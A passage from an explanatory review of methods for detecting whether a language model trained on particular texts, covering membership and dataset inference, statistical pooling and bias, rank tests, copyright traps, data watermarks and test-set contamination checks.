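With this schedule, the effects of the higher learning rate early in the run and the longer training that followed almost cancel out. Across all the documents, 68% of the highest measured effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The real losses must be larger, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 steps later on average, when some of the effect had already faded.

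In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) had found a related pattern in full pretraining. They used the published checkpoints of the Pythia models, so they did not have to rerun any of the training. For each group of training sequences, they measured how much the log-probability rose between a checkpoint just before the model trained on the group and a later one, then subtracted the rise on held-out sequences over the same period. The difference is the effect of training on the group, provided that the log-probability of both sets of sequences would have risen equally without that training.

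The immediate effect rose and fell with the learning rate, and larger models kept more of it. By the end of the first epoch, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups, and it was strongest for the groups seen most recently. Since Lesci and colleagues sampled only about a hundred sequences per group, they could have missed small effects that remained.

*Hubble* (2025) also found more memorization of text inserted later. It trained models from scratch on text with planted passages, biographies and test questions. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion parameters no longer showed memorization of them at the end. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. So the nearly equal results for early and late documents in OLMo's mid-training shouldn't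 be expected under other learning-rate schedules.

The closest test of a single passage in pretraining is much smaller. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained four groups of eight GPT-2 models, using eight seeds in each group. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch for three of the groups. Two groups received different 194-token passages of ordinary prose, and the third received random characters. The fourth group kept the original row.

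Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than models that had trained on the other passage. The advantage was 0.039 nats per token for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and it appeared with every seed. At the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093, neither distinguishable from zero.

This shows that one exposure has an immediate effect in pretraining too, but not that the effect disappears. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.025 nats for one passage and 0.079 nats for the other at the end of training. Both thresholds are larger than the average effect of 0.0221 nats in OLMo's mid-training.

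The final weights, by contrast, were far from those of the matching model without the insertion. The distance was 44% of that between two models with different seeds, and it was nearly the same whether the inserted text was prose or random characters. A large difference in the weights is therefore weak evidence of which text caused it.

### Up to thirty-two copies

Some arXiv papers went into OLMo's mid-training several times. The last column divides the effect by the number of copies.

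| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Standardized effect | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | not given | not given | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | not given | 100% | 0.023 |

Each copy adds about the same amount to the effect, even at 32 copies. Banaei and colleagues fitted the effect to a power of the number of copies and got an exponent of 1.00, which means the two are proportional. The average of many vectors behaves the same way, except that the spread of its scores stays constant. In the two-run comparison, the spread roughly doubles between one and eight copies, so the standardized effect grows less than fourfold.

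A document becomes more likely to be detected than missed somewhere between four and eight copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are uncertain because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies from 2 to 16, and 40 pairs for 32. Even with eight copies, only 13% of flagged documents would be in the training data if 0.2% of all candidates were, rising to 81% if 5% were.

The spacing between copies seems to matter little over this short stage. Four copies packed into 1% of the run had an average effect of 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole run, though only 60 pairs had the packed copies.

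Mid-training data can also repeat pages from pretraining. Banaei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia pages that the model had seen in pretraining, and compared them with other pages it had also seen in pretraining but that they left out of mid-training. The test distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.957, although the effect per token, at 0.0164, was slightly smaller than for new Wikipedia pages.

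### After the model becomes an assistant

The models people use have usually been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions. Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's published post-training procedure, with the same data, order and seeds for both. The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. Preference training then makes the better of two answers more likely, and finally reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

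| Stage completed | Average effect (nats per token) | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference training | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

About 89% of the average effect remains after post-training, so a developer can't rely on ordinary post-training to erase it. However, post-training changes which documents have the strongest traces. After reinforcement learning, the pairs' differences had a correlation of only 0.32 with their differences before post-training.

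The advantage of forum posts over arXiv papers almost disappeared. The AUC for forum posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers rose from 0.718 to 0.737. These results depend on a reference model that went through the same post-training, so an outsider would have to reproduce that step too.

### From mid-training to pretraining

All of these measurements come from one small model and its last 50 billion tokens before post-training. Each inserted document began at the start of a 4,096-token window, both in training and when the team scored it. In ordinary training, a document often starts partway through a window, after unrelated text, which may make it harder to detect.

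The experiment inserted thousands of documents together, so it didn't measure the effect of adding just one. *Hubble* gives some reassurance, because its 1-billion-parameter model with all the planted texts behaved much like three models that each had only one kind of planted text (copyright, privacy or test-question). But this check compares broad kinds of text, so it would not reveal whether one arXiv paper helped the model predict another. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, replacing a single row changed the model's final predictions by 0.052 nats per token on a similar passage it had never seen. Even with a nearly perfect reference model, a detection test therefore needs matched non-members for comparison.

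A rough calculation, which Banaei and colleagues don't make, suggests that the average pretraining passage leaves a smaller trace than their documents did. An effect of 0.0221 nats is 0.032 bits per token. If each of the 50 billion mid-training tokens had that effect, the total would be 1.6 billion bits. Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can hold 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, which is more than enough for that total.

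The same effect over 4 trillion pretraining tokens would require 128 billion bits, about 35 times the model's capacity of 3.6 billion bits. Spread evenly, that capacity would allow only 0.0009 bits, or 0.0006 nats, per token. If the differences between partners still had a standard deviation of 0.0309, a collection-level test would need about 15,000 pairs instead of 13.

This is only a consistency check. A lower loss isn't the same as stored information, because part of the improvement may come from learning something general that the partner document doesn't share. The capacity estimate also comes from models that saw random tokens many times. Capacity isn't divided equally among passages either, so a model could retain far more than 0.0006 nats per token from a passage that has unusual wording or appears near the end of pretraining.

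## Pooling weak evidence over long documents and collections

A change of 0.0006 nats per token is far too small to detect in one passage, but an average over thousands of passages might reveal it. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, tried averaging with models trained on hospital notes. They scored single text samples, then averaged the error over all the samples from one patient or hospital admission. The averages revealed more about membership than single samples did.

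### What averaging removes

Pooling m texts raises the separation from s to s√m only if training changed the average score, the errors in different texts are independent, and the comparison texts come from the same population as the suspected ones.

Suppose a tester averages scores over m documents of T tokens each. If the tokens vary independently, the squared error of that average has three parts:

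error² = c² + a²/m + b²/(mT)

The a term is the variation between documents, b is the random variation between tokens, and c is any difference between the suspected texts and the comparison texts as groups. Longer documents reduce only b, more documents reduce both a and b, and neither reduces c.

For a single document, m is 1, so the error can't fall below a. Based on the share of variance that Banaei and colleagues attributed to token noise, making the texts infinitely long would lower the standard deviation by only 5% for arXiv papers, and by 26% for the shorter Wikipedia and Stack Exchange texts.

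Adding documents helps more. When Banaei and colleagues used the checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference, the AUC rose from 0.603 for one document to 0.771 for groups of ten, where the √m rule predicts 0.80.

### From paragraphs to collections

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured the gain at each step for scores that need only the tested model. They used Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and took members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its held-out portions. They cut documents into "paragraphs" of up to 2,048 tokens, the models' maximum input length.

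The method computed ten scores for each paragraph: perplexity, perplexity of the lowercased text, zlib and seven versions of Min-K%. It learned how to weight them from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. A statistical test then compared all the paragraphs of a document or collection with paragraphs from known non-members, and the result was the pooled score.

Single sentences, with 43 tokens on average, were mostly at chance. The table gives AUCs for larger units with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its last column applies the √m rule to the paragraph figure, counting each document as one paragraph:

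AUC for m texts = Φ(√m · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one text))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

| Source | Paragraph | Document | 500 documents (± standard deviation over five runs) | √m rule for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 ± 0.025 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 ± 0.132 | 0.90 |
| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 ± 0.340 | 0.73 |
| Court opinions | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.551 ± 0.126 | 0.93 |

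The rule fits the first three sources well, though an appendix gives 0.557 for arXiv paragraphs, which would raise the prediction above 0.99. It fails for court opinions, where paragraphs scored as well as Wikipedia's but pooling added almost nothing. A few extreme scores distorting the average don't seem to explain this failure, since a test based on ranks reached only 0.594. Pooling can therefore fail even when paragraphs score better than chance.

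Pooling fails when the paragraph score is at chance. GitHub paragraphs had an AUC of 0.494, and collections of 500 GitHub documents had an AUC of 0.497. Pooling also fails when a document has too few paragraphs. Puerto and colleagues show a case where the paragraph score was good enough but each document had only three paragraphs. By the √m rule, three paragraphs raise an AUC of 0.53 only to 0.55.

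By one estimate, pooling is useful only when the paragraph AUC is at least about 0.51. At that level, the AUC for collections was between 0.5 and 0.65, and it was between 0.6 and 0.9 when the paragraph AUC was 0.53.

The way they built the collections helps explain the large spread between runs. The Pile holds out only 4,800 arXiv documents, so they drew 1,000 overlapping collections from one pool of members and another of non-members. Any chance difference between the pools then affects every collection. With N documents in each pool, the pools' averages typically differ by about

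√(2m/N)

standard deviations of a collection's average. For m = 500 and N = 4,000 this is 0.5, enough to move the AUC from 0.50 to 0.64 or 0.36 without any effect of training. The arXiv result is too strong for this explanation, but the Hacker News result could easily be chance.

More training on the same text makes pooling much more effective. After Puerto and colleagues trained the smaller model for four further epochs on held-out Wikipedia text, the AUC rose to 0.577 for paragraphs and reached 0.997 for collections of 500 documents.

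### How a small bias becomes certainty

Suppose a novelist compares a model's loss on published and unpublished passages. The model trained on neither set, but its loss is 0.05 nats per token lower on the published passages because an editor smoothed the prose. If losses vary between passages with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, this bias is a tenth of a standard deviation and gives an AUC of 0.53, which most people would dismiss as noise.

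With m passages in each set, the two averages differ by 0.1 · √(m/2) standard errors. The table shows the chance that a one-sided test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate is positive for training. For comparison, the last column shows the case with no bias but a real training effect of 0.02 nats.

| Passages in each set | Bias of 0.05, no training | Training effect of 0.02, no bias |
|---|---|---|
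| 10 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 17% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 23% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |

With 10,000 passages, the test almost always gives a tiny p-value and leads to the false conclusion that the developer trained on them. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two populations did not differ. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but either training or editing could have caused it.

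This also happens with real text, as when Banaei and colleagues compared arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts. While testing their WildTrace benchmark, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that two groups of non-members from different domains can look like a group of members and a group of non-members.

### Dataset inference

A tester could instead skip the comparison set and apply a fixed threshold to a collection's average score. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) found that the results depend heavily on the threshold. In its experiments, thresholding the average loss classified datasets perfectly for one Pythia model but scored zero for two larger ones.

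Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, compare two sets of text on the same model, in five steps:

1. The author supplies the suspected texts and a private comparison set that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester divides each set into halves, A and B.
2. For every text, the tester computes 52 membership scores, including the loss, zlib, Min-K%, comparisons with altered copies and comparisons with other models.
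3. The tester uses the A halves to fit a weighted sum of these scores that best predicts which set a text came from.
4. The tester applies the same weights to the B halves. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, then gives a p-value.
5. The tester repeats this with ten random splits and combines the p-values:

p = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

A combined p-value below 0.1 counts as detection. Maini and colleagues learn the weights because no single score worked on every part of the Pile, and one that beat chance on one part could fall below chance on another.

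One study tested Pythia models on all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each. For the 12-billion-parameter model, every p-value was below 0.1, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. About 100 texts were enough to detect training data in more than half of the parts. Detection worked better with larger models and with models trained on data that still contained duplicates.

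The check for false positives compared two halves of the held-out text, with 500 texts in each. All the p-values were above 0.1 (above 0.5, according to the paper's introduction). The formula for combining p-values is strict, since ten p-values of 0.01 give a combined value of 0.096 and ten of 0.3 give 0.97.

These checks show that false alarms are rare when both sets come from the same population, as two halves of one held-out set do. They don't show how common false alarms are when the populations differ. Learned weights make such a mismatch riskier, because the fitting step gives weight to anything that separates the two sets, whether it is a difference in style or a trace of training.

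### Where the comparison set comes from

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested dataset inference in what looks like the ideal case. They shuffled one blogger's posts, split them into three groups and fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group for a single epoch. They then ran dataset inference on the other two groups, which the model had not trained on. The test gave a false positive every time, with a p-value of 0.002 for five passages per post and below 0.001 for ten or more.

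Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the groups, because each post has its own topic. But they had assigned the posts at random, so the groups should not differ systematically. A violation of the independence condition is a more likely cause. The t-test treats 25 passages from one post as independent evidence, even though they share a topic. If the A and B halves contain passages from the same posts, the weights learned from A can also reflect peculiarities of those posts that recur in B. Splitting by post and giving each post one score would avoid both problems, but would leave far fewer data points.

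Most authors don't have even this much unpublished text. Maini and colleagues suggest using discarded drafts, since only one draft of a chapter usually reaches print. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object that publishing a text changes what other people write. Reviewers and fans repeat the printed sentences, so a model that never trained on the book may predict them better than the discarded ones. Authors also choose the final draft for a reason, so it differs from the others before anyone quotes it. Choosing the published version at random would remove that difference, but the author has to do so before publication.

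Puerto and colleagues propose using documents that a publisher removed while cleaning its data. These are probably non-members, but the publisher removed them because they differed in some way from the ones it kept.

### Results on open models

Benchmark makers usually publish a training split and a test split, which seems to provide a ready-made comparison set. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested dataset inference and two other collection-level methods on 25 open models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

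Dataset inference got 28 of 32 results right on randomly split text from the Pile. The four errors were failures to detect training on web pages from Common Crawl. On three sizes of OLMo 2, it correctly detected training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. But it also reported training on two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, for all three models. Zarzecki and colleagues count these six results as false positives and suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

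Some of the six may not be errors. Shi and colleagues list FLAN among OLMo 2's mid-training data, and FLAN rewrites existing datasets, including DROP, as instructions. If DROP's questions remained after the developer's filtering, the test's result for DROP was correct. Even with an open model, it can be hard to establish which texts were not in the training data.

Zarzecki and colleagues found that dataset inference made the opposite error on specialised medical models, missing training on the medical exam questions in MedQA-USMLE for every one they tested. They also tried it on commercial models, where it flagged GSM8K for the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families but not for Gemma 3. They infer that Gemma 3 probably didn't train on GSM8K's training split, but that conclusion is too strong because the method missed known training data in the medical models.

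### Generating the comparison set

Zhao and colleagues generate the missing comparison set. Paraphrases from GPT-4 didn't work, because a small classifier could distinguish them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

The final method cuts the author's texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and shuffles them. It fine-tunes a language model on some of the snippets, then has the model write new endings for the others from their beginnings. The real endings become the suspected set and the generated ones the comparison set. The classifier's AUC drops to 0.52.

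Even that small difference would produce false certainty in a large sample. Zhao and colleagues therefore train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, and the second also uses the tested model's membership scores. If the model trained on the author's text, the second should do better, so they test whether

E[c₂(generated) − c₂(real)] > E[c₁(generated) − c₁(real)]

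where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to an ending being generated, and E is the average over pairs of endings. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human writing. They therefore restrict the weights so that a high loss can't count as evidence of membership.

For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, tested on 16 parts of the Pile, p-values were at most 0.04 for the member sets and from 0.06 to 1.00 for the non-member sets, so a threshold of 0.05 classified every set correctly. But four non-member sets had p-values below 0.1, contrary to the paper's statement that all exceeded it, and would be false positives at Maini and colleagues' threshold. In the blog experiment, the p-value was 0.01 for the posts used in training and 0.13 for the others.

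Zarzecki and colleagues had less success. They first generated endings using only 2,000 documents per source, which is closer to the size of a typical benchmark. A classifier using only the text could easily spot the generated endings, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.90. The test detected none of the 16 cases of real training and gave four false positives, all on Hacker News.

They repeated the test with endings released by Zhao and colleagues, who had trained their generator on nearly all the available text. This time the test produced no false positives, but it still missed 9 of the 16 cases of real training. A synthetic comparison set can therefore prevent false accusations when there is enough text to train a good generator, but an author with only a few books may not have enough.

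### What a collection result means

A test that finds no evidence of a dataset doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, make this point and propose a separate test for absence, called PRISM. They start with a reference model that wasn't trained on the dataset, then train a copy of it both on the dataset and to imitate the tested model. PRISM ranks the documents by Min-K%++ score under each model. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the original reference's than to the copy's, PRISM classifies the dataset as absent from the tested model's training data.

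Extra training can change these rankings a lot. When Shetty and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on another 6 billion tokens, including held-out arXiv papers, its rank correlation with a larger Pythia model on those papers fell from 0.82 to 0.45. A single exposure early in pretraining is much harder to detect. If it raises every document's score by about the same small amount, the ranking hardly changes, and PRISM could wrongly clear a developer who trained on the whole collection once.

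If the comparison set is sound, a positive result is evidence that the developer used some of the collection or very similar text, but it doesn't show how much. If the developer used a share q of the documents, the average effect is q times what it would be if they had used all of them, so a strong effect in a few documents can look the same as a weak effect in all of them. The number of texts needed grows as 1/q², so detecting the use of a tenth of a collection takes about a hundred times as many texts as detecting the use of all of it.

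*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) tries to estimate the share q for image generators. Its method creates synthetic non-members and finds the mixture of members and non-members that best explains the suspected images' scores. It also passes the suspected images through an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds them, so that they contain artefacts similar to those in the synthetic ones.

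A positive result also doesn't identify a particular document. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes its related method for detecting benchmark contamination as a test on two sets rather than a classifier for individual items. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 articles and a developer trained on 300 of them. A large enough test could establish that the developer used some. But if the publisher then looked for the 300 with a score that catches 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 11 articles that the developer used and 7 that it didn't.

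Shetty and colleagues note that developers often take text in bulk from a source, so evidence that a developer used part of a publisher's archive makes it more likely that the developer used any given article in it. This inference is weaker when the developer discards most of what it collects, as the Olmo 3 team did when it removed duplicate web pages.

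## Tests that rest on a random choice

A positive test on a collection is convincing only if the comparison set is sound, and an outsider can seldom show that it is. Zhang and colleagues, who also objected to using discarded drafts as a comparison set, argue that ordinary membership inference can't prove that a developer trained on a text, even if its scores improve. They accept three kinds of proof. Two require the text's owner to make a random choice before publishing, and the third requires the model to recite the text verbatim.

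### Why an ordinary score is not a proof

Their argument has four premises:

1. To convince a third party such as a judge, the owner has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if it hadn't trained on the text. That takes a test with a low and known false-positive rate.
2. This rate concerns one text and many possible models. Suppose the developer collects a dataset that contains the text, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags the text after a deletion.
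3. Measuring that chance requires models trained on the same data without the text. For a commercial model these don't exist, and an outsider can't make them, because the data and training procedure are secret and the training costs too much.
4. Known non-members can't replace the missing models, since they show how one model treats many other texts.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. Zhang and colleagues support it with an invented example. Models that never trained on a certain text give it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would be wrong about this text half the time but would never wrongly flag any other unseen text, no matter how many were tested. The example is extreme, but Hayes and colleagues found a milder version when changing the order of the training batches reversed many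 of their membership decisions.

Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces differences in style, but it can't test older texts. The stated date may also be wrong. If the developer copied a news site a year before the cutoff, the training data contains thousands of the site's older articles but none from the final month.

The argument shows that no outsider can certify an error rate for a test of one already published text on a closed model. Scores are still useful because they can change the odds of membership, though they don't prove it. The third premise fails for a fully open model, as Banaei and colleagues showed by comparing two nearly identical runs of OLMo 2.

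*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an answer. It offers an add-on for existing attacks that guarantees a limit on the expected share of non-members among the flagged texts. But a tester with one finished model still has to learn how unseen texts score, so it's hard to see how the guarantee could avoid the need for comparable non-members. Loosening the definition of membership to include close paraphrases doesn't solve the problem either. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who tampers with the training data can push existing tests well below chance, even under the looser definition.

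### One string out of a thousand

The rank test avoids the missing models by making the text random instead. Before publishing, the owner lists k strings made in the same way, such as nine-digit article numbers, draws one at random and puts it in the text. Once the model is out, the owner computes its loss on all k strings and sorts them from lowest to highest. If the published string comes in place r, the p-value is

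p = r/k

If a model didn't train on the published string, its ranking of the strings doesn't depend on which one the owner drew. Some strings may be easier for the model to predict, but the owner was equally likely to draw the string at any place in the ranking. With k = 1,000, the published string has one chance in 1,000 of ranking first by luck, so first place gives p = 0.001, and any of the first 50 places is significant at the 5% level. A string that is unusually easy to predict causes a false alarm only if the owner drew it. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data or train a second model.

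The choice of string must not influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites mention Harry Potter so often. Hidden random characters meet the condition, since nobody quotes them. The owner should also deposit the list and the draw with a third party beforehand. Otherwise a dishonest owner could test 1,000 strings afterwards and claim to have published whichever ranked highest.

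The random draw controls false alarms but doesn't make the trace any stronger. If training shifts the string's score by s standard deviations of the unused strings' scores, and the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of a result at the 5% level is

1 − Φ(1.645 − s)

For s = 0.66 this is 16%. The published string has an even chance of ranking first out of 1,000 when s is about 3.2.

### Copyright traps

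Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch people who copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea in a real pretraining run. Their model, CroissantLLM, has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. They used another model, LLaMA-2 7B, to generate traps of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted each trap into one public-domain book between 1 and 1,000 times. Training went through the books twice, so the model saw each trap twice as many times as it was inserted.

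They generated the non-member sequences in the same way but left them out of the training data. The table gives the AUC of their best score, which is the model's loss on a sequence divided by LLaMA-2's loss on the same sequence.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
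| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

With 500 sequences in each group, these figures have a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the table is close to chance. Even the best result required 1,000 copies of a 100-token sequence, or 100,000 tokens, about as many as in the average book in the experiment. By the bell-curve formulas, an AUC of 0.748 would give a rank test at the 5% level only a 24% chance of detecting one such trap.

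Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, those with stranger wording were easier to detect, and the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to 0.8 for the least predictable. Two existing methods for whole documents did worse on books without traps, with AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524.

Meeus and colleagues didn't use a rank test, but an owner could add one by generating a list of traps and drawing from it.

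### Random characters and hashes

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) have the owner append the same randomly chosen string of characters to every document in a collection, then compare the model's loss on that string with its losses on other random strings. In one-epoch training runs on 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the result up to about 200 documents, after which the loss on the string was too low to fall much further. Longer strings kept helping, because the average loss over more tokens varies less from string to string.

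They then marked 256 documents with 80 random characters and increased the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens. The mark weakened in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

To study a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used strings that were already in its training data. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking codes computed from files. They looked up common hashes from Stack Exchange in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and compared BLOOM's loss on each with its loss on random codes of the same length. The losses reliably differed by at least two standard deviations once a hash occurred more than about 90 times. For some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, the difference was ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences.

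BLOOM is a favourable case because it trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,300 for CroissantLLM, so dilution was far less severe. The placement of the copies probably matters too. Two long hashes gave weak results despite occurring many times, and Wei and colleagues found that most of those occurrences were in a single document. Each of CroissantLLM's traps was also repeated within a single book. With 1,000 copies in a book of average length, about ten fall in each 2,048-token window, and the model can predict the later ones by copying the first, which leaves less to memorise during training.

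### Repeating a string without losing it

At web scale, a string that occurs once leaves too faint a trace to detect, while one that occurs hundreds of times looks like junk a developer would want to delete. Filters that compare whole documents leave traps in place, but filters that compare shorter passages remove them. The teams behind two web corpora, RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, deleted exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, and the team behind Dolma, the corpus used for the first OLMo models, removed repeated paragraphs. If such a filter leaves one copy out of a thousand, the owner's string occurs only once, as in the first row of the table.

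Shilov and colleagues designed their near-copies to get past such filters. Replacing four of a trap's 100 tokens in each copy barely reduced detection. When the replacements were in random positions, though, the longest unbroken stretch shared by any two copies averaged 61 tokens, which a 50-token filter would catch. Spacing the replacements evenly cut the longest shared stretch to 41 tokens, and the AUC was 0.861 instead of 0.869. With eight evenly spaced replacements, the longest shared stretch was 21 or 22 tokens and the AUC was 0.834.

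These figures come from fine-tuning CroissantLLM, with ten copies of each trap. In the same model's pretraining, ten exact copies of a 100-token trap gave an AUC of only 0.552. So near-copies can be almost as effective as exact ones, but ten of either are probably far too few for a long pretraining run. A developer who knows about the traps could also filter them out.

An owner could instead draw a different random string for every page, compare the model's score for each string with its scores for that string's unused alternatives, and average the differences. Filters for duplicates would not find these strings, and the random draws would rule out the biases that invalidate ordinary collection tests. If one copy of a 100-token trap gives an AUC of 0.55, about 200 pages would be enough for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. That estimate is optimistic, because the plain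 loss had an AUC of 0.482 on the same traps.

### Marks in the wording itself

A watermark can also be spread across a whole collection of documents without repeating any string. In the most common design, the random choice is a secret key that divides the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens. A language model then paraphrases the documents, using the favoured tokens more often than it otherwise would. A model trained on the paraphrases becomes slightly more likely to produce those tokens.

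*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual formula for the p-value can fail because it ignores interactions between the model, the documents and the key. The researchers replaced it with a rank test that compares the model's score under the real key with its scores under many unused keys. In fine-tuning runs of 131 million tokens with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the test perfectly separated models trained on marked text from those that were not when marked text made up 6.3% of the tokens, though there were only two models of each kind. When marked text made up 0.05%, or about 71,000 tokens, the result was near chance. Ordinary loss-based tests did at least as well in most settings, but they used matching clean data, which a real data owner often lacks.

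That test requires the model's next-token predictions, but the one Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) describe in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* needs only the text the model writes. They draw 250 secret pairs of words at random and have GPT-5 edit a set of benchmark questions so that the two words of a pair occur together more often. Then they ask the suspected model for 20,000 new questions and check whether the secret pairs occur together more often than other pairs. The p-value is the chance that a random set of 250 pairs would occur together at least as often as the secret ones.

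Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, for three epochs on 1,000 edited questions at a time. Their test succeeded at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs. The method from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which scores only the positions where the next word is uncertain, succeeded in 36. They could still detect the mark when other text made up more than 95% of the fine-tuning tokens. But three passes over a small dataset at the end of training are much easier to detect than one pass in the middle of pretraining.

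Other designs plant information rather than a pattern. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes invented facts in ordinary prose, which filters are less likely to remove. The owner can check for them by questioning the finished chatbot. The drawback for a newspaper or an encyclopedia is that it would have to publish false information. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes five kinds of hidden marker for use in court, but estimates their strength from earlier studies of membership inference.

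A positive result for any of these marks shows that the model trained on marked text, but not where the developer got that text, since another site may have copied the page along with its mark. The marks also can't help with a text that the owner published unmarked before the model's training.

### The published order of a test set

Some existing datasets already contain a usable random choice. The questions in a benchmark usually come in an arbitrary order, and everyone downloads the same file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the model's probability for the file in its published order with its probability for the same questions in shuffled orders. If the published order was random and the model never trained on the file, it should be no more probable than the others. With m shuffles,

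p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Every order contains the same questions, so the test needs no matched non-members. But 100 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/101, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into 50 sections, compare each section with the average of its own shuffles, and test whether the mean difference is above zero.

They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia, and added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. The p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48 for the three sets included once, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets included 10 to 100 times. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies. The model was trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, so a heavily trained model of the same size would probably need more copies.

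Anyone who can get token probabilities can run this test. A positive result shows that the model trained on the file in its published order, but a negative one doesn't rule out that it saw the questions shuffled, reworded or one at a time. The published order must also be random. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, weren't in random order, because the test flagged them for a model that couldn't have trained on them. They left those files out. With a model trained only on medical papers, the test gave no false alarms on their seven other benchmarks. They found little sign of contamination in four widely used open models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline given that they ran dozens of tests.

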